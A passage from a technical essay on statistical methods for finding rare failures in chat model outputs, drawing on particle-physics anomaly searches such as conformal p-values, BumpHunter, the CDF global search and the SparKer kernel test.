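A change of variable divides both densities by the same f′(x), which cancels in their ratio. The ratio also rises where ordinary-looking outputs occur too often, so it answers both objections. Kasieczka and colleagues estimated it by training a classifier to distinguish a sample of normal points from one that also contained anomalies, and the classifier performed equally well in all three sets of coordinates. However, anomalies made up 10% of the mixed sample. The classifier has to learn the difference from the failures, and ten failures in a million outputs may not be enough. Replacing p_test with a guess about how failures are distributed avoids that problem, but the tester then has to specify the failure at least roughly.

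Localised scores address a different weakness: a fault in one small part of an output can get lost in a score for the whole. ("Localised" here refers to parts of a single output, not to a region of the representation.) Mendiratta, Weitz and Duarte (2026), in *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow*, tested one in a simulated calorimeter, a detector that absorbs particles and records the energy they deposit. Their detector has 504 cells. A normalizing flow, a network that computes a reversible change of coordinates, turns the 504 energies into 504 new numbers z. For ordinary photons, these numbers should follow independent standard normal distributions. Leaving out a constant, the density score for the pattern of energies is

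½ Σ z² − log |det J|

where det J is the many-dimensional counterpart of f′.

The anomalies came from a hypothetical particle that decays into two photons. At the two decay positions the researchers examined most closely, the photons' energy deposits overlapped and looked much like those of one photon. The researchers set the threshold so that one ordinary photon in 1,000 would cross it. With the full likelihood, which also accounts for the energy in each layer, 0.6% of the anomalies crossed the threshold at one position and 4.5% at the other.

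The researchers then divided the detector into 14 overlapping regions, such as the four cells around the point where the particle enters. For each region G with |G| cells, they computed

s_G = (Σ z² − |G|) / √(2|G|)

with the sum taken over that region only, and used the largest of the 14 values as the score. Without any retraining of the flow, this caught 96% and 97% of the anomalies.

Summing over a region avoids the kind of dilution that irrelevant dimensions cause in a long embedding. An excess of 30 in four cells is less than one standard deviation of the sum over all 504 cells, but more than ten standard deviations of the sum over those four. In the experiment, about half of the excess fell in the four central cells. The log |det J| term obscured the excess further in the full likelihood, because it varied among ordinary photons about ten times as much as ½ Σ z² did.

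This is strong evidence that a model can contain the relevant information even when its whole-output likelihood gives a poor result. The method still depends on choosing sensible regions. Every particle in the simulation entered at the same point, so when the researchers shifted ordinary photons by 8 centimetres, the score flagged more than 99.9% of them. When the two photons were closer together than the smallest cells, none of the scores was much use.

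A tester of chat models could score each sentence or tool call separately and keep the highest score, so that a long and otherwise normal reply would not hide one strange sentence. Replies lack the fixed layout of a detector, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement would carry over. Localised scores also can't flag a sentence that is ordinary in itself but appears too often.

### Turning a score into a p-value

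A tester cannot interpret a raw score of 40 without knowing how often normal outputs score that high. A conformal p-value gives this frequency without assuming anything about the distribution of scores.

The tester first sets aside n reference outputs that play no part in building the score. This matters because scores tend to be too low for outputs the program has already used. In a nearest-neighbour search, for instance, a reference output would be its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero. The tester then scores the n outputs and the test output, and counts how many of the n have a score at least as high as the test output's score s:

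p = (1 + number of reference scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

If 999 reference outputs are available and four of them score at least as high as the test output, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

This works because, if the test output is normal and comes from the same source as the n reference outputs, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. The chance that it ranks in the top 1% is therefore at most 1%. This requires the n + 1 outputs to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution.

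The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when the test output outscores every reference output. With 999 reference outputs, any reply that scores above all of them gets a p-value of 0.001, no matter how far above. A five-sigma result for one output would need more than three million reference outputs.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the reference samples the tester might have drawn. If a sample happens to contain few high scores, every test output looks slightly stranger than it should. With 999 reference outputs and a 1% threshold, the true false-positive rate typically varies by about 0.3 percentage points from one reference sample to another. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) constructs stricter p-values whose guarantee holds, with high probability, for the particular reference sample in use.

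*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) shows what happens when exchangeability fails. The paper applies conformal p-values to a classifier's anomaly scores on simulated particle collisions. The test collisions came from a range of masses where a new particle would appear, and the reference collisions came from outside that range. Ordinary collisions differ slightly between the two sets, so 8.7% of the ordinary test collisions had p-values of 0.05 or less, rather than the expected 5%. Over about 62,000 test collisions, this discrepancy produced an apparent excess of 46 sigma. Only 377 of the collisions involved the new particle, far too few to explain the excess. Increasing the number of reference collisions from 100 to 380,000 left the rate at 8.7%.

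They corrected the p-values by weighting each reference collision according to how much more common its score was in the test range. After that, 3,116 collisions had p-values of 0.05 or less, against an expected 3,103, an excess of 0.2 sigma. But the weights come from the test sample, so the correction makes part of any real anomaly look normal, and it roughly doubled the median p-value of the new-particle collisions. The corrected search missed the small signal in the original data. When the researchers raised the share of new-particle collisions to 1.3% and allowed only slight contamination of the reference, the search found them at 7.4 sigma.

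For a generative model, using the same prompts for both samples prevents much of this trouble. A tester can also compute p-values separately for each kind of prompt, comparing code with code and Portuguese with Portuguese. Araz and Spannowsky give an artificial example with six groups in which the pooled p-values looked correct overall, but their average within a group, which should be 0.5, ranged from 0.33 to 0.66. Computing the p-values separately for each group fixed this, but the smallest p-value possible in each group then depends on how many reference outputs that group has.

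### Ten failures in a million outputs

Even perfectly calibrated p-values can produce an unusable list. Suppose a test sample of 1,000,000 outputs contains 10 failures, and the tester flags every output with a p-value of 0.01 or less. The tester will flag about 1% of the 999,990 normal outputs, or about 10,000 false alarms. If the tester also flags all 10 failures, roughly one flagged output in 1,000 is a failure. Reading the list at one minute per output would take about 167 hours.

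A threshold of one in 100,000 would cut the false alarms to about ten, but it would require at least 99,999 reference outputs and a much better score than the usual benchmarks suggest. If the scores of normal outputs and failures both follow normal distributions with the same spread, a method with an AUROC of 0.90 catches only 0.7% of failures at that threshold, and one with an AUROC of 0.98 catches about 9%. Procedures that control the false discovery rate are a better way to choose the threshold, but they can't make a weak score separate failures from normal outputs.

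Failures are still 100 times more common in the list of 10,000 than in the original sample. That may be good enough if a capable language model can check the flagged outputs cheaply and identify the failures.

### When to score outputs singly

Scoring outputs one at a time is the right method when each failure is strange by itself, as Claude's stray Thai characters were. It doesn't need failures to form a cluster, so it can find a fault that appears only once in the sample. It also suits a live system that has to decide whether to withhold a reply before the user sees it.

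I would start with the distance to the k-th nearest reference output, since more elaborate scores have shown no clear advantage on text. For long outputs, I would also score parts separately. The tester should set the false-positive rate according to how many flagged outputs someone can check. If the failures would look unremarkable when read one by one, comparing whole samples of outputs is a better use of effort.

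## Comparing whole samples and counting in fixed regions

A whole-sample test reduces the comparison between a test sample and a reference sample to one number and one p-value. It suits a fault that changes a large share of a model's outputs, even if each change is too slight to notice. It is nearly useless for detecting a failure that affects one output in 10,000. Those few failures can be very strong evidence if the tester instead counts outputs in a small region where the failures are concentrated.

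### Three whole-sample tests

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one measured property, such as reply length. For each length x, let F(x) be the share of replies with at most x words. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two samples' shares:

D = maxₓ |F_test(x) − F_ref(x)|

If 42% of test replies and 40% of reference replies have at most 150 words, and no other length gives a wider gap, D is 0.02. Kolmogorov and Smirnov calculated how large D becomes by chance, so the tester doesn't need to simulate it. Choudalakis (2011), in *On hypothesis testing, trials factor, hypertests and the BumpHunter*, warns physicists that the KS test ignores a difference in the total number of events. This doesn't matter for a chatbot tester, who decides how many outputs to draw.

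Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare outputs of any kind, including whole texts. It requires a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures how similar two outputs are. For distributions P and Q,

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are independent outputs from P, y and y′ are independent outputs from Q, and E denotes an average. The first two terms are the average similarities within each distribution, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. If P and Q are the same, the terms cancel.

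The kernel k determines which differences between the samples affect MMD. *AgentProv* (2026), a method for auditing how models choose tools, uses a very simple kernel, in which k is 1 if two outputs fall in the same category and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then the sum of the squared differences between the two samples' category frequencies, so in this case MMD compares counts in fixed bins.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used MMD to check whether companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models were serving the models Meta had released. Its kernel counts the positions at which two replies have the same token (a word or part of a word). In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. The test found that 11 of 31 commercial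 services differed from Meta's weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

A classifier two-sample test trains a classifier on part of the data to tell which sample an output came from, then measures its accuracy on the rest. If the samples are of equal size and come from the same distribution, no classifier can beat 50% except by chance. But accuracy near 50% can also mean that the classifier is too weak to detect a difference. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish models' replies from those of quantised versions, with accuracies between 48.7% and 51.7%. Gao and colleagues' test, however, often detected the same kind of change.

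Other tests use nearest neighbours. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) pools the samples and counts the reference points whose nearest neighbour is also a reference point. If the samples differ, reference points tend to lie closer to one another, so the count rises. The paper applies this test to a language model's internal activations to detect made-up answers.

### Detecting a general decline in quality

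Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and they need to know whether the compressed version is worse. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts McNemar's 1947 statistical test for this purpose. Both versions answer the same benchmark questions, and the test uses only the "flips", the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the versions are equally good, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other, so the number of flips for the worse behaves like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses.

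In one compressed version of Llama-3.1 8B, roughly 1,240 of about 25,000 answers went from right to wrong and 1,040 went from wrong to right, 9% in total. Accuracy fell by only 0.79 percentage points, but the p-value for the drop was about 0.00002. Treating the two accuracy figures as coming from different sets of questions would typically overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2, which is another reason to give both models the same prompts.

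Kübler and colleagues seem to overstate their evidence when they say that their tests can confidently attribute even a drop of 0.3% to real degradation. The p-value for that drop, on Llama-3.3 70B, was 0.025. They examined 13 compressed versions and flagged a version if any of three related tests gave a p-value below 0.05, so one result of this strength could easily be chance. Their evidence for drops of 0.6 points or more is much stronger.

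Their pooled test adds up the flips from all the benchmarks. Their max-drop test takes only the benchmark with the largest standardised decline and simulates how large that maximum would be by chance. In synthetic experiments, the pooled test had more power when the damage was spread over many benchmarks, and the max-drop test had more when it affected only one. On a version of Llama-3.1 8B with 8-bit weights, the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21 and the max-drop test gave 0.014. This pattern is consistent with a localised decline, but it may also be due to chance.

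They also recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip, because these use compute without adding evidence. In ten slightly randomised runs of the original model, 5,604 of one benchmark's 12,032 questions never flipped. The remaining questions accounted for most of the flips that compression caused. This approach is poorly suited to finding unknown failures, because a new failure may well appear on questions that the old model always got right.

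### Why rare failures disappear

Suppose a test sample of 100,000 outputs contains ten that share a failure, and the tester counts how many outputs are longer than the normal median. On average, half of the 99,990 normal outputs are longer. If all ten failures are too, the expected count is 49,995 + 10 = 50,005, which is 5 more than it would be without the failure. The standard deviation of the count is √(100,000 × ½ × ½) = 158. At the same failure rate, the tester would need 900 million outputs to detect this failure at three sigma.

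The standard tests do no better:

- Ten failures can change the KS statistic D by at most 0.0001. Two failure-free samples of 100,000 outputs typically have a D of about 0.004.
- A classifier that recognised all ten failures and guessed on everything else would gain about five correct answers over pure guessing. On 100,000 outputs from each sample, the number of correct guesses has a standard deviation of 224.
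- In the nearest-neighbour test, ten failures that lie close together and away from most normal outputs are the nearest neighbours of hardly any reference points, so they barely change the count.
- Simply running the same model again flipped 1.3% of the scores in Kübler and colleagues' experiments. On 100,000 questions, that is 1,300 flips, and the difference between flips for the worse and flips for the better would vary by about 36. Ten new wrong answers would not stand out, even if the benchmark's scoring caught all of them.

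For MMD, the effect follows from the definition. Every kernel corresponds to a list of features φ such that k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y), and MMD² is the squared distance between the two distributions' average features. If a share λ of the test outputs are failures, the average for the test distribution is (1 − λ) times the normal average plus λ times the failures' average. The difference between the test and normal averages is therefore λ times the difference between the failures' average and the normal average, and squaring it gives

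MMD²(test, normal) = λ² MMD²(failures, normal)

In the example λ is 0.0001, so λ² is one in 100 million. If the kernel takes values between 0 and 1, MMD² between the failures and the normal outputs is at most 2, so the signal is at most 0.00000002. With n outputs in each sample and a typical broad kernel, the estimate of MMD² varies by chance on the order of 1/n, which is 0.00001 here. The tester would need something like 100 million outputs per sample to bring this variation down to about the size of the signal. Cai and colleagues saw the same effect at much higher rates, where an MMD test lost power when only some of the outputs came from the altered model.

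Smaller bins don't rescue a test that adds up the results from all of them. Suppose the tester divides the representation into 100,000 bins that each normally contain one output, and all ten failures land in the same bin. Pearson's chi-square statistic is

t = Σᵢ (dᵢ − μᵢ)² / μᵢ

where dᵢ is the number of outputs observed in bin i and μᵢ is the number expected. The bin with the failures has 11 outputs instead of one, so it contributes 100 to the total. A normal bin contributes about 1. But the sum over 100,000 normal bins varies by about 550 by chance, so the extra 99 disappears. The tester has the right bin and loses the evidence by adding it to everything else.

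When the two samples come from different models, a whole-sample test has the opposite problem. A new version of a chat model usually differs from the old one in style, so with enough outputs the test will reject the null hypothesis whether or not the new version has a rare failure. Gao and colleagues distinguished every pair of models they tried with 100% power, except for some pairs within the Llama family.

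Whole-sample tests are still a cheap way to check the set-up, by comparing the old model's dummy test sample with its reference sample.

### Counting in one small region

As estimated earlier, the number of normal outputs in a region varies by about its square root, so a smaller region gives stronger evidence as long as it still contains the failures.

For small counts, the tester should replace the square-root rule with the exact Poisson probability. If the region normally holds μ outputs, the probability of d or more is

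P(d, μ) = Σ_{k ≥ d} e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

The table applies this to the ten failures among 100,000 outputs, assuming the tester knows the expected count exactly and chose the region beforehand.

| Region's share of normal outputs | Expected count | Observed count | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50,000 | 50,005 | 0.49 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 0.38 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 20 | 0.003 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 11 | 0.00000001 |
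| 1 in 500,000, with two of the ten failures | 0.2 | 2 | 0.02 |

A region ten times too wide weakens the evidence from one in 100 million to about one in 300. A region that is too narrow also weakens it. The last row shows the case where the tester cuts the best region into five equal pieces and the failures divide evenly among them.

In practice, the expected count is uncertain because it is estimated from a reference sample. Suppose the reference contains 1,000,000 outputs, ten of which fall in the region that holds 11 test outputs. If nothing is wrong, each of these 21 outputs had a one in 11 chance of coming from the test sample, because the test sample supplied one eleventh of all the outputs. The binomial probability that 11 or more of the 21 came from the test sample is about 0.0000005. This is 50 times larger than the Poisson figure, because ten reference outputs leave the true rate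 quite uncertain.

Smaller references make the test much weaker. With 300,000 reference outputs, three of them in the region, the p-value is 0.00004. With 100,000, only one in the region, it rises to 0.003, which weakens the test as much as making the region ten times too wide. A large reference is especially useful when the expected count is close to zero.

### Scanning many regions

A tester who doesn't know where the failures are has to count in many regions. The regions are "fixed in advance" if the tester defines them without looking at the test sample.

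The simplest regions are bins based on recorded properties. A tester could sort replies by language, tools called and reason for ending, then divide each group by length. An excess in one of these bins is easy to interpret because the bin already has a description, such as "short Portuguese replies that called the browser".

Clusters are useful for embeddings, which have no natural categories. The tester fits the clusters to reference outputs set aside for this purpose, then assigns every other output to its nearest cluster. Chen and colleagues' safety detector used at most 200 clusters. If 200 clusters divided 100,000 normal outputs equally, each would hold 500, and ten failures in one cluster would raise its count by less than half a standard deviation. Finding the failures in the example would require clusters hundreds of times smaller.

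Bins and clusters have fixed edges, and an edge can cut a group of failures in two. Sliding windows avoid this by overlapping. The tester moves a window along a measured property in small steps and tests for an excess at each position. Statisticians call the most extreme result over all the windows a scan statistic.

### BumpHunter

BumpHunter is a scan for excesses, or "bumps", in one measured variable. Physicists usually apply it to a mass calculated from the particles in each collision. Choudalakis describes the procedure:

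1. Divide the variable into narrow bins and choose a window width, measured in bins.
2. Place the window at one end. Count the events inside it, d, and look up the number expected, μ.
3. If d is greater than μ, calculate the Poisson probability P(d, μ). Otherwise, set the p-value to 1.
4. Move the window by about half its width and repeat until it reaches the other end. Then repeat the scan with other widths.
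5. Take the smallest p-value from all the windows and compute t = −log p_min.
6. Generate many datasets from the null hypothesis and run the whole scan on each. The share with a t at least as large as the observed one is the p-value for the scan.

The last step accounts for the number of windows searched and for the similarity of results from overlapping windows. A chatbot tester can produce the failure-free datasets by shuffling the labels "reference" and "test" within each prompt. If the analyst estimates the expected counts from the data, as physicists sometimes do by fitting a smooth curve, each failure-free dataset needs its own estimate too.

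Choudalakis tested BumpHunter on the Banff Challenge, a set of statistical problems for particle physicists. The challenge spread about 1,000 ordinary events over an interval, with far more at one end than the other, and added a narrow bump in one of three places. He measured BumpHunter's power at a false-positive rate of 1% and, for comparison, ran a likelihood-ratio test that was given the bump's location and shape.

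| Average extra events | Ordinary events nearby | Power of BumpHunter | Power of the targeted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | about 470 | 21% | 58% |
| 10 | about 9 | 29% | 58% |
| 1.4 | about 0.2 | 11% | 37% |

The targeted test detected 76 extra events among 470 ordinary ones about as often as it detected 10 among 9. The square-root rule predicts this, since both excesses are about 3.5 times the square root of the ordinary count. The table also shows how much power a search can lose when the bump's location isn't known in advance. This disadvantage disappears with larger bumps. When Choudalakis added an average of 40 events in the middle location and treated the expected counts as known, BumpHunter detected the bump in nearly every trial and put its window in the right place. An ordinary chi-square test was much less sensitive than BumpHunter in two of the three locations.

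BumpHunter can optionally require the areas on both sides of the window to look normal, so that it ignores broad mismatches, but this quality rule can also reject real bumps. When Choudalakis combined it with a limit on window width, the largest bumps spilled into the side areas and were rejected, and the power never reached 100%. A chatbot tester who discards every excess with abnormal neighbours could likewise miss a failure because it was more common or more varied than expected.

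One variant of the method, TailHunter, uses only windows that extend to the last event, so it would suit a failure that produces extremely long replies. Another variant scans two datasets and adds their t values if both have a bump in about the same place. That could help when the same fault is expected in two products, but it assumes that the fault affects both.

### The general collider searches

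The best-documented large scan of this kind comes from CDF, an experiment at the Tevatron collider. In *Global Search for New Physics with 2.0/fb at CDF*, Aaltonen, Adelman and colleagues (2008) sorted more than four million collisions into 399 "final states" according to the number and kinds of particles detected. They took the expected count for each final state from a simulation of the Standard Model, which had known flaws, so they adjusted it with 43 correction factors fitted to the data. They kept this correction model simple because a more flexible one might have absorbed a real signal.

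They compared the total counts first. The largest discrepancy was a deficit of 4.3 sigma in one type of collision, with 690 observed where the simulation predicted 818. Correcting for having looked at 399 types reduced this to 2.7 sigma. The largest excess, 1,371 collisions where the simulation predicted 1,218, fell from 4.0 to 2.2 sigma. After the correction, none of the 399 counts differed significantly from the simulation.

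Next they used KS tests to compare the shapes of 19,650 distributions of measured properties, such as the angle between two jets (sprays of particles). Even after correction, 555 differed by more than three sigma. They attributed all 555 to the simulation or its corrections, and said 81% most likely came from a single problem with how the simulation handled low-energy jets.

The third step was a bump hunt in 5,036 mass distributions, using an earlier version of the method. The window was twice as wide as the detector's typical measurement error. To qualify, a bump needed at least five events, and the areas beside it had to fit the simulation reasonably well and better than the window did. In 2,316 distributions, at least one bump qualified. For each distribution, the researchers estimated P_a, the probability that chance would produce a more significant bump anywhere in it. They then calculated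 the probability that at least one of the N distributions would reach that level:

P_b = 1 − (1 − P_a)ᴺ

They decided to treat a bump as possible new physics if P_b reached three sigma. According to *General Searches for New Physics* (2008), that required about five sigma in a single distribution. Only one bump passed, an excess in the combined mass of four jets that was 5.7 sigma within its own distribution and 4.1 sigma overall. The researchers again blamed the simulation of low-energy jets.

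The last step, SLEUTH, scanned for excesses at high total momentum, measured across the beam. Its most striking result had an overall p-value of 0.08, far from the researchers' threshold of 0.001. They noticed that the four most discrepant types all contained an electron and a muon with the same charge. They called this intriguing, but they had found the pattern only after looking at the results and could not easily estimate its significance. A chatbot tester who notices that the top four regions all involve recipes has the same problem, and should check the pattern on new replies.

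Later experiments at the Large Hadron Collider used the same approach. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) describe two of them in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*. In the ATLAS experiment, researchers sorted collisions into 704 classes and kept 686 for the statistical analysis. They scanned two distributions in each class, the total invariant mass and a related quantity called the effective mass, making 1,372 scans in all. To calibrate the result, they reran the entire search on simulated data without a signal and recorded the most significant deviation from each run.

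MUSiC, the equivalent search at the CMS experiment, covers hundreds of final states and calibrates the results in two stages. For each distribution, the researchers use about 100,000 simulated datasets to find how often chance produces a deviation as significant as the observed one anywhere in that distribution. They then simulate all the distributions together to find how often at least one would give a p-value as small as the smallest observed. The amount of computation grows with the number of final states, bins and simulated datasets. For a chatbot tester, most of this takes little computation, because shuffling labels and recounting requires no new replies.

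The CDF search is good evidence that scanning thousands of distributions can work in practice, but the discrepancies that survived its statistical correction came from the simulation it used as a reference. Replicas generated from a flawed reference reproduce its chance fluctuations but can't reveal its errors. If the reference is instead a sample of real replies to the same prompts, it avoids the errors of a simulation, though changes in style between model versions could easily fill the list of findings too.

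### Why fixed grids fail in high dimensions

The collider searches examined one variable at a time. Amram and colleagues point out that this ignores information in combinations of variables, so the searches would probably miss an anomaly in a final state with many ordinary collisions. A reply can likewise have an ordinary length, topic and tone that almost never occur together. Dividing all the properties at once could isolate such a reply, but the number of regions grows too quickly as properties are added.

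If a tester divides each property into ten intervals, five properties give 100,000 cells. That is an average of one normal output per cell in a sample of 100,000, as in the best row of the earlier table. Ten properties give ten billion cells, nearly all of them empty. An embedding may contain 256 numbers or more, and splitting the ranges of just 17 of them in half produces 131,072 cells, so the tester would have to ignore at least 239 others.

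Cell edges also become harder to avoid as the number of properties grows. If a group of failures spans a tenth of an interval in each property, the chance that no edge cuts it is about 0.9 for one property, 0.59 for five, 0.35 for ten and two in a trillion for 256. Overlapping windows would solve this, but with 20 window positions per property, there would be more than three million windows for five properties and more than ten trillion for ten.

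The finest possible grid gives every distinct text its own cell. Gao and colleagues tried this with a kernel that is 1 for identical replies and 0 otherwise. Given enough samples, this test can in theory detect any difference between two models. But Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁵ possible replies of 50 tokens, so a small sample may contain no two identical replies, leaving the test with nothing to compare. The test's power fell quickly as replies became longer, while their kernel based on matching tokens kept much more of its power.

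Clusters avoid most of the empty space because they are fitted to the reference outputs. But if those outputs are all normal, a cluster will form around a failure only by chance. Ten similar failures are instead assigned to the nearest cluster, which may already contain hundreds of normal replies.

Fixed regions therefore work well for a handful of recorded properties, such as language, tool calls and length, and a tester should probably scan these before trying anything more complicated. For a long embedding, the tester has to learn the regions from the data, so that they depend on where the test sample differs from the reference.

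## Learning from the data where the samples differ

A tester who can't define useful regions in advance can train a model to find them. Training requires only the labels "test" and "reference", which the tester already has for every output. The model learns where test outputs are more common than the reference predicts, and the tester then checks whether chance could produce a difference that large.

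### How a classifier estimates a density ratio

Suppose the two samples are of equal size. A classifier gives each output x a number c(x), its estimate of the probability that x came from the test sample. Training usually penalises it by −log c(x) for each test output and −log(1 − c(x)) for each reference output. If a share s of the outputs near x are test outputs, the average penalty there is

−s log c − (1 − s) log(1 − c)

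This is smallest when c = s. Since s is p_test/(p_test + p_ref), a well-trained classifier gives

c(x) / (1 − c(x)) ≈ p_test(x) / p_ref(x) = r(x)

Amram and colleagues call this the likelihood-ratio trick. In a region with 30 test outputs and 10 reference outputs, c should be 0.75 and r should be 3.

When a failure is rare, r is close to 1 almost everywhere. In the earlier example, ten failures among 100,000 test outputs fall in a region that normally holds one output. The ratio there is about 11, but the region contains only about 12 of the 200,000 outputs in the two samples. A flexible classifier will find many regions like it by chance. If we divided the 200,000 outputs into groups of 12 neighbours, about 50 groups would contain at least 11 test outputs even if both samples came from the same distribution.

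A larger reference makes these false clusters much rarer. With 1,000,000 reference outputs, the region would hold about ten of them alongside the 11 test outputs. If we divided all 1,100,000 outputs into groups of 21, we would expect about 0.03 groups to contain at least 11 test outputs by chance.

### The likelihood-ratio test

Accuracy is a poor way to judge such a classifier when failures are rare. The New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM), which Raffaele D'Agnolo and Andrea Wulzer proposed for collider data, uses a likelihood ratio instead.

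Let n(x|H₀) be the density of test outputs that the tester expects under the null hypothesis H₀, scaled so that it adds up to the expected number of outputs. The alternative hypothesis multiplies this density by a factor that can vary from place to place:

n(x|H_f) = n(x|H₀) exp(f(x))

The value of f is zero where nothing has changed and log 2 where outputs are twice as common as they should be. It is negative where outputs are rarer than they should be, so the method can also detect when a model has stopped giving a warning.

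If the counts follow Poisson distributions, the log-likelihood of the test sample D under a density n is, apart from a constant,

Σ_{x in D} log n(x) − ∫ n(x) dx

Subtracting the value under H₀ from the value under the alternative leaves

Σ_{x in D} f(x) − ∫ n(x|H₀) (exp(f(x)) − 1) dx

The tester has no formula for n(x|H₀), but can estimate the integral by a sum over the reference sample R, with each output weighted by w, the size of the test sample divided by the size of the reference. Reversing the sign gives the loss function that training minimises:

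L[f] = w Σ_{x in R} (exp(f(x)) − 1) − Σ_{x in D} f(x)

The test statistic is twice the largest log-likelihood ratio that training can find:

t = −2 min L[f]

With unlimited data and no restriction on f, the minimum is at f(x) = log[n_test(x)/n(x|H₀)], the logarithm of the density ratio.

A simple case shows how this relates to counting. Let f equal a constant a inside one region and zero outside it. If the region contains d test outputs and the reference predicts μ, then t is largest when a = log(d/μ), which gives

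t = 2 [d log(d/μ) − (d − μ)]

For 11 outputs where the reference predicts one, t is 32.8. Its square root, 5.7, is close to the 5.6 sigma given by the exact Poisson probability. NPLM therefore works much like counting outputs in a region, except that it learns the region through training.

This freedom lets the model overfit. With no restrictions, it could raise f without limit at every test output that has no identical reference output, making t infinite. Even a restricted model fits some chance clusters, so t is well above zero when nothing is wrong. This overfitting is a form of look-elsewhere effect. The tester therefore repeats the whole training on calibration replicas, which are failure-free datasets, to see how large t becomes without a failure. The same overfitting occurs on the replicas, so it doesn't inflate the false-positive rate, but it does reduce power.

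*Learning to Validate Generative Models* (Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues, 2025) used a version of NPLM with thousands of kernels, and its results let us estimate the loss of power. In one experiment, the failure-free values of t approximately followed a chi-square distribution with 98 degrees of freedom, which has a standard deviation of 14. A failure that added 33 to t would therefore raise it by only about 2.4 standard deviations. With 10 degrees of freedom, the standard deviation would be 4.5, and the same failure would raise t by more than seven standard deviations. This is a good reason to use a model with few adjustable parts when failures are rare.

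### How SparKer works

SparKer, which Grosso and colleagues first posted in November 2025 and have since revised, builds f from a handful of Gaussian kernels, five by default. A kernel is a smooth bump in the representation space with a centre μᵢ and a width σ:

kᵢ(x) = exp(−‖x − μᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Each kernel has an amplitude aᵢ, positive for an excess and negative for a deficit. The full model is

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ pᵢ(x) kᵢ(x), where pᵢ(x) = kᵢ(x) / Σⱼ kⱼ(x)

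The shares pᵢ(x) add up to one, and the kernel nearest to x gets most of the weight. This formula is a softmax, and its effect is called competition. When two positive kernels overlap, the stronger one pushes the other away, so they tend to settle in different places. In a one-dimensional test with anomalies at −5 and −10, two kernels both ended up at −10 without the softmax but covered both anomalies with it.

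Training starts with all amplitudes at zero and the centres at randomly chosen data points. A positive kernel moves towards nearby test outputs and away from nearby reference outputs. Where the samples are balanced, these effects roughly cancel.

During training, the kernels narrow from a width of twice the 99th percentile of the distances between pairs of outputs to half the 1st percentile. Wide kernels can respond to distant outputs, and narrow ones can isolate a small cluster. In a test with a single anomaly at −10 and normal data centred on −3 and 3, a kernel with a fixed width of 1 found the anomaly. Much wider kernels failed to settle on it, and much narrower ones barely moved because they were too far away. Shrinking the width also found the anomaly, without anyone having to guess the right width.

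SparKer also clips the amplitudes so that they can't exceed a fixed limit. A narrow kernel of amplitude a on top of one isolated test output, with no reference outputs nearby, adds about 2a to t, so one strange but harmless reply could dominate the test if a were unlimited. The limit allows several similar replies to contribute more than a single one. The researchers set the limit using only anomaly-free data.

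Nobody knows beforehand which width will suit the failure, so SparKer computes a p-value p_σ at each of m widths and combines them:

T = −½ log(min p_σ) − (1/2m) Σ log p_σ

The first term is large if one width gives a very small p-value, and the second is large if many widths give fairly small ones. To get a p-value from T, the tester has to compare it with the values of T from the calibration replicas.

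The number of replicas limits how small the final p-value can be, just as the number of reference outputs limits a conformal p-value. Grosso and colleagues used 300 replicas in most of their experiments, so no p-value could fall below 1/301, or 0.0033. That is low enough for a test with a 5% false-positive rate, but a three-sigma result would require about 740 replicas, each with its own training run.

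### Why few and narrow kernels help

The best evidence for using few kernels comes from simulated collisions that produce two muons. Each trial contained about 8,000 ordinary collisions and about ten from a hypothetical heavy particle, with five measured properties per collision. At a 5% false-positive rate, SparKer detected the added collisions in 70% of trials with two kernels but only 32% with five. The extra kernels had no further signal to fit, and they gave the model more ways to fit chance clusters.

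A tester who doesn't know how many kinds of failure to expect can't choose the best number of kernels. Grosso and colleagues also combined the results for two and five kernels into one test, which detected 66%. The combined test is probably a better choice than either number alone.

The next table compares the default version of SparKer with three other methods, all at a 5% false-positive rate. The other methods are a version of NPLM with 1,000 kernels with fixed centres, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and the average distance from test outputs to their nearest reference outputs.

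| What the researchers changed | SparKer, 5 kernels | NPLM, 1,000 kernels | MMD | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added 90 points to 2,000, in a dense area (1 dimension) | 92% | 84% | 100% | 9% |
| Added 5 points to 2,000, in the far tail (1 dimension) | 86% | 67% | 7% | 82% |
| Added 40 points to 4,000, in a dense area (2 dimensions) | 27% | 30% | 28% | 8% |
| Added 4 points to 4,000, in an empty gap (2 dimensions) | 50% | 14% | 18% | 76% |
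| Added about 10 collisions to 8,000 (5 dimensions) | 32% | 30% | 7% | 40% |
| Narrowed one of four normal clusters (2 dimensions) | 37% | 90% | 91% | 0% |

SparKer is rarely the best method in this table, but it is the only one that never falls below 25%. That consistency is valuable to a tester who doesn't know what the failure looks like. The design is a disadvantage in the last row, because narrowing a whole cluster changes a large share of the data slightly, and a model with five small bumps describes such a change poorly.

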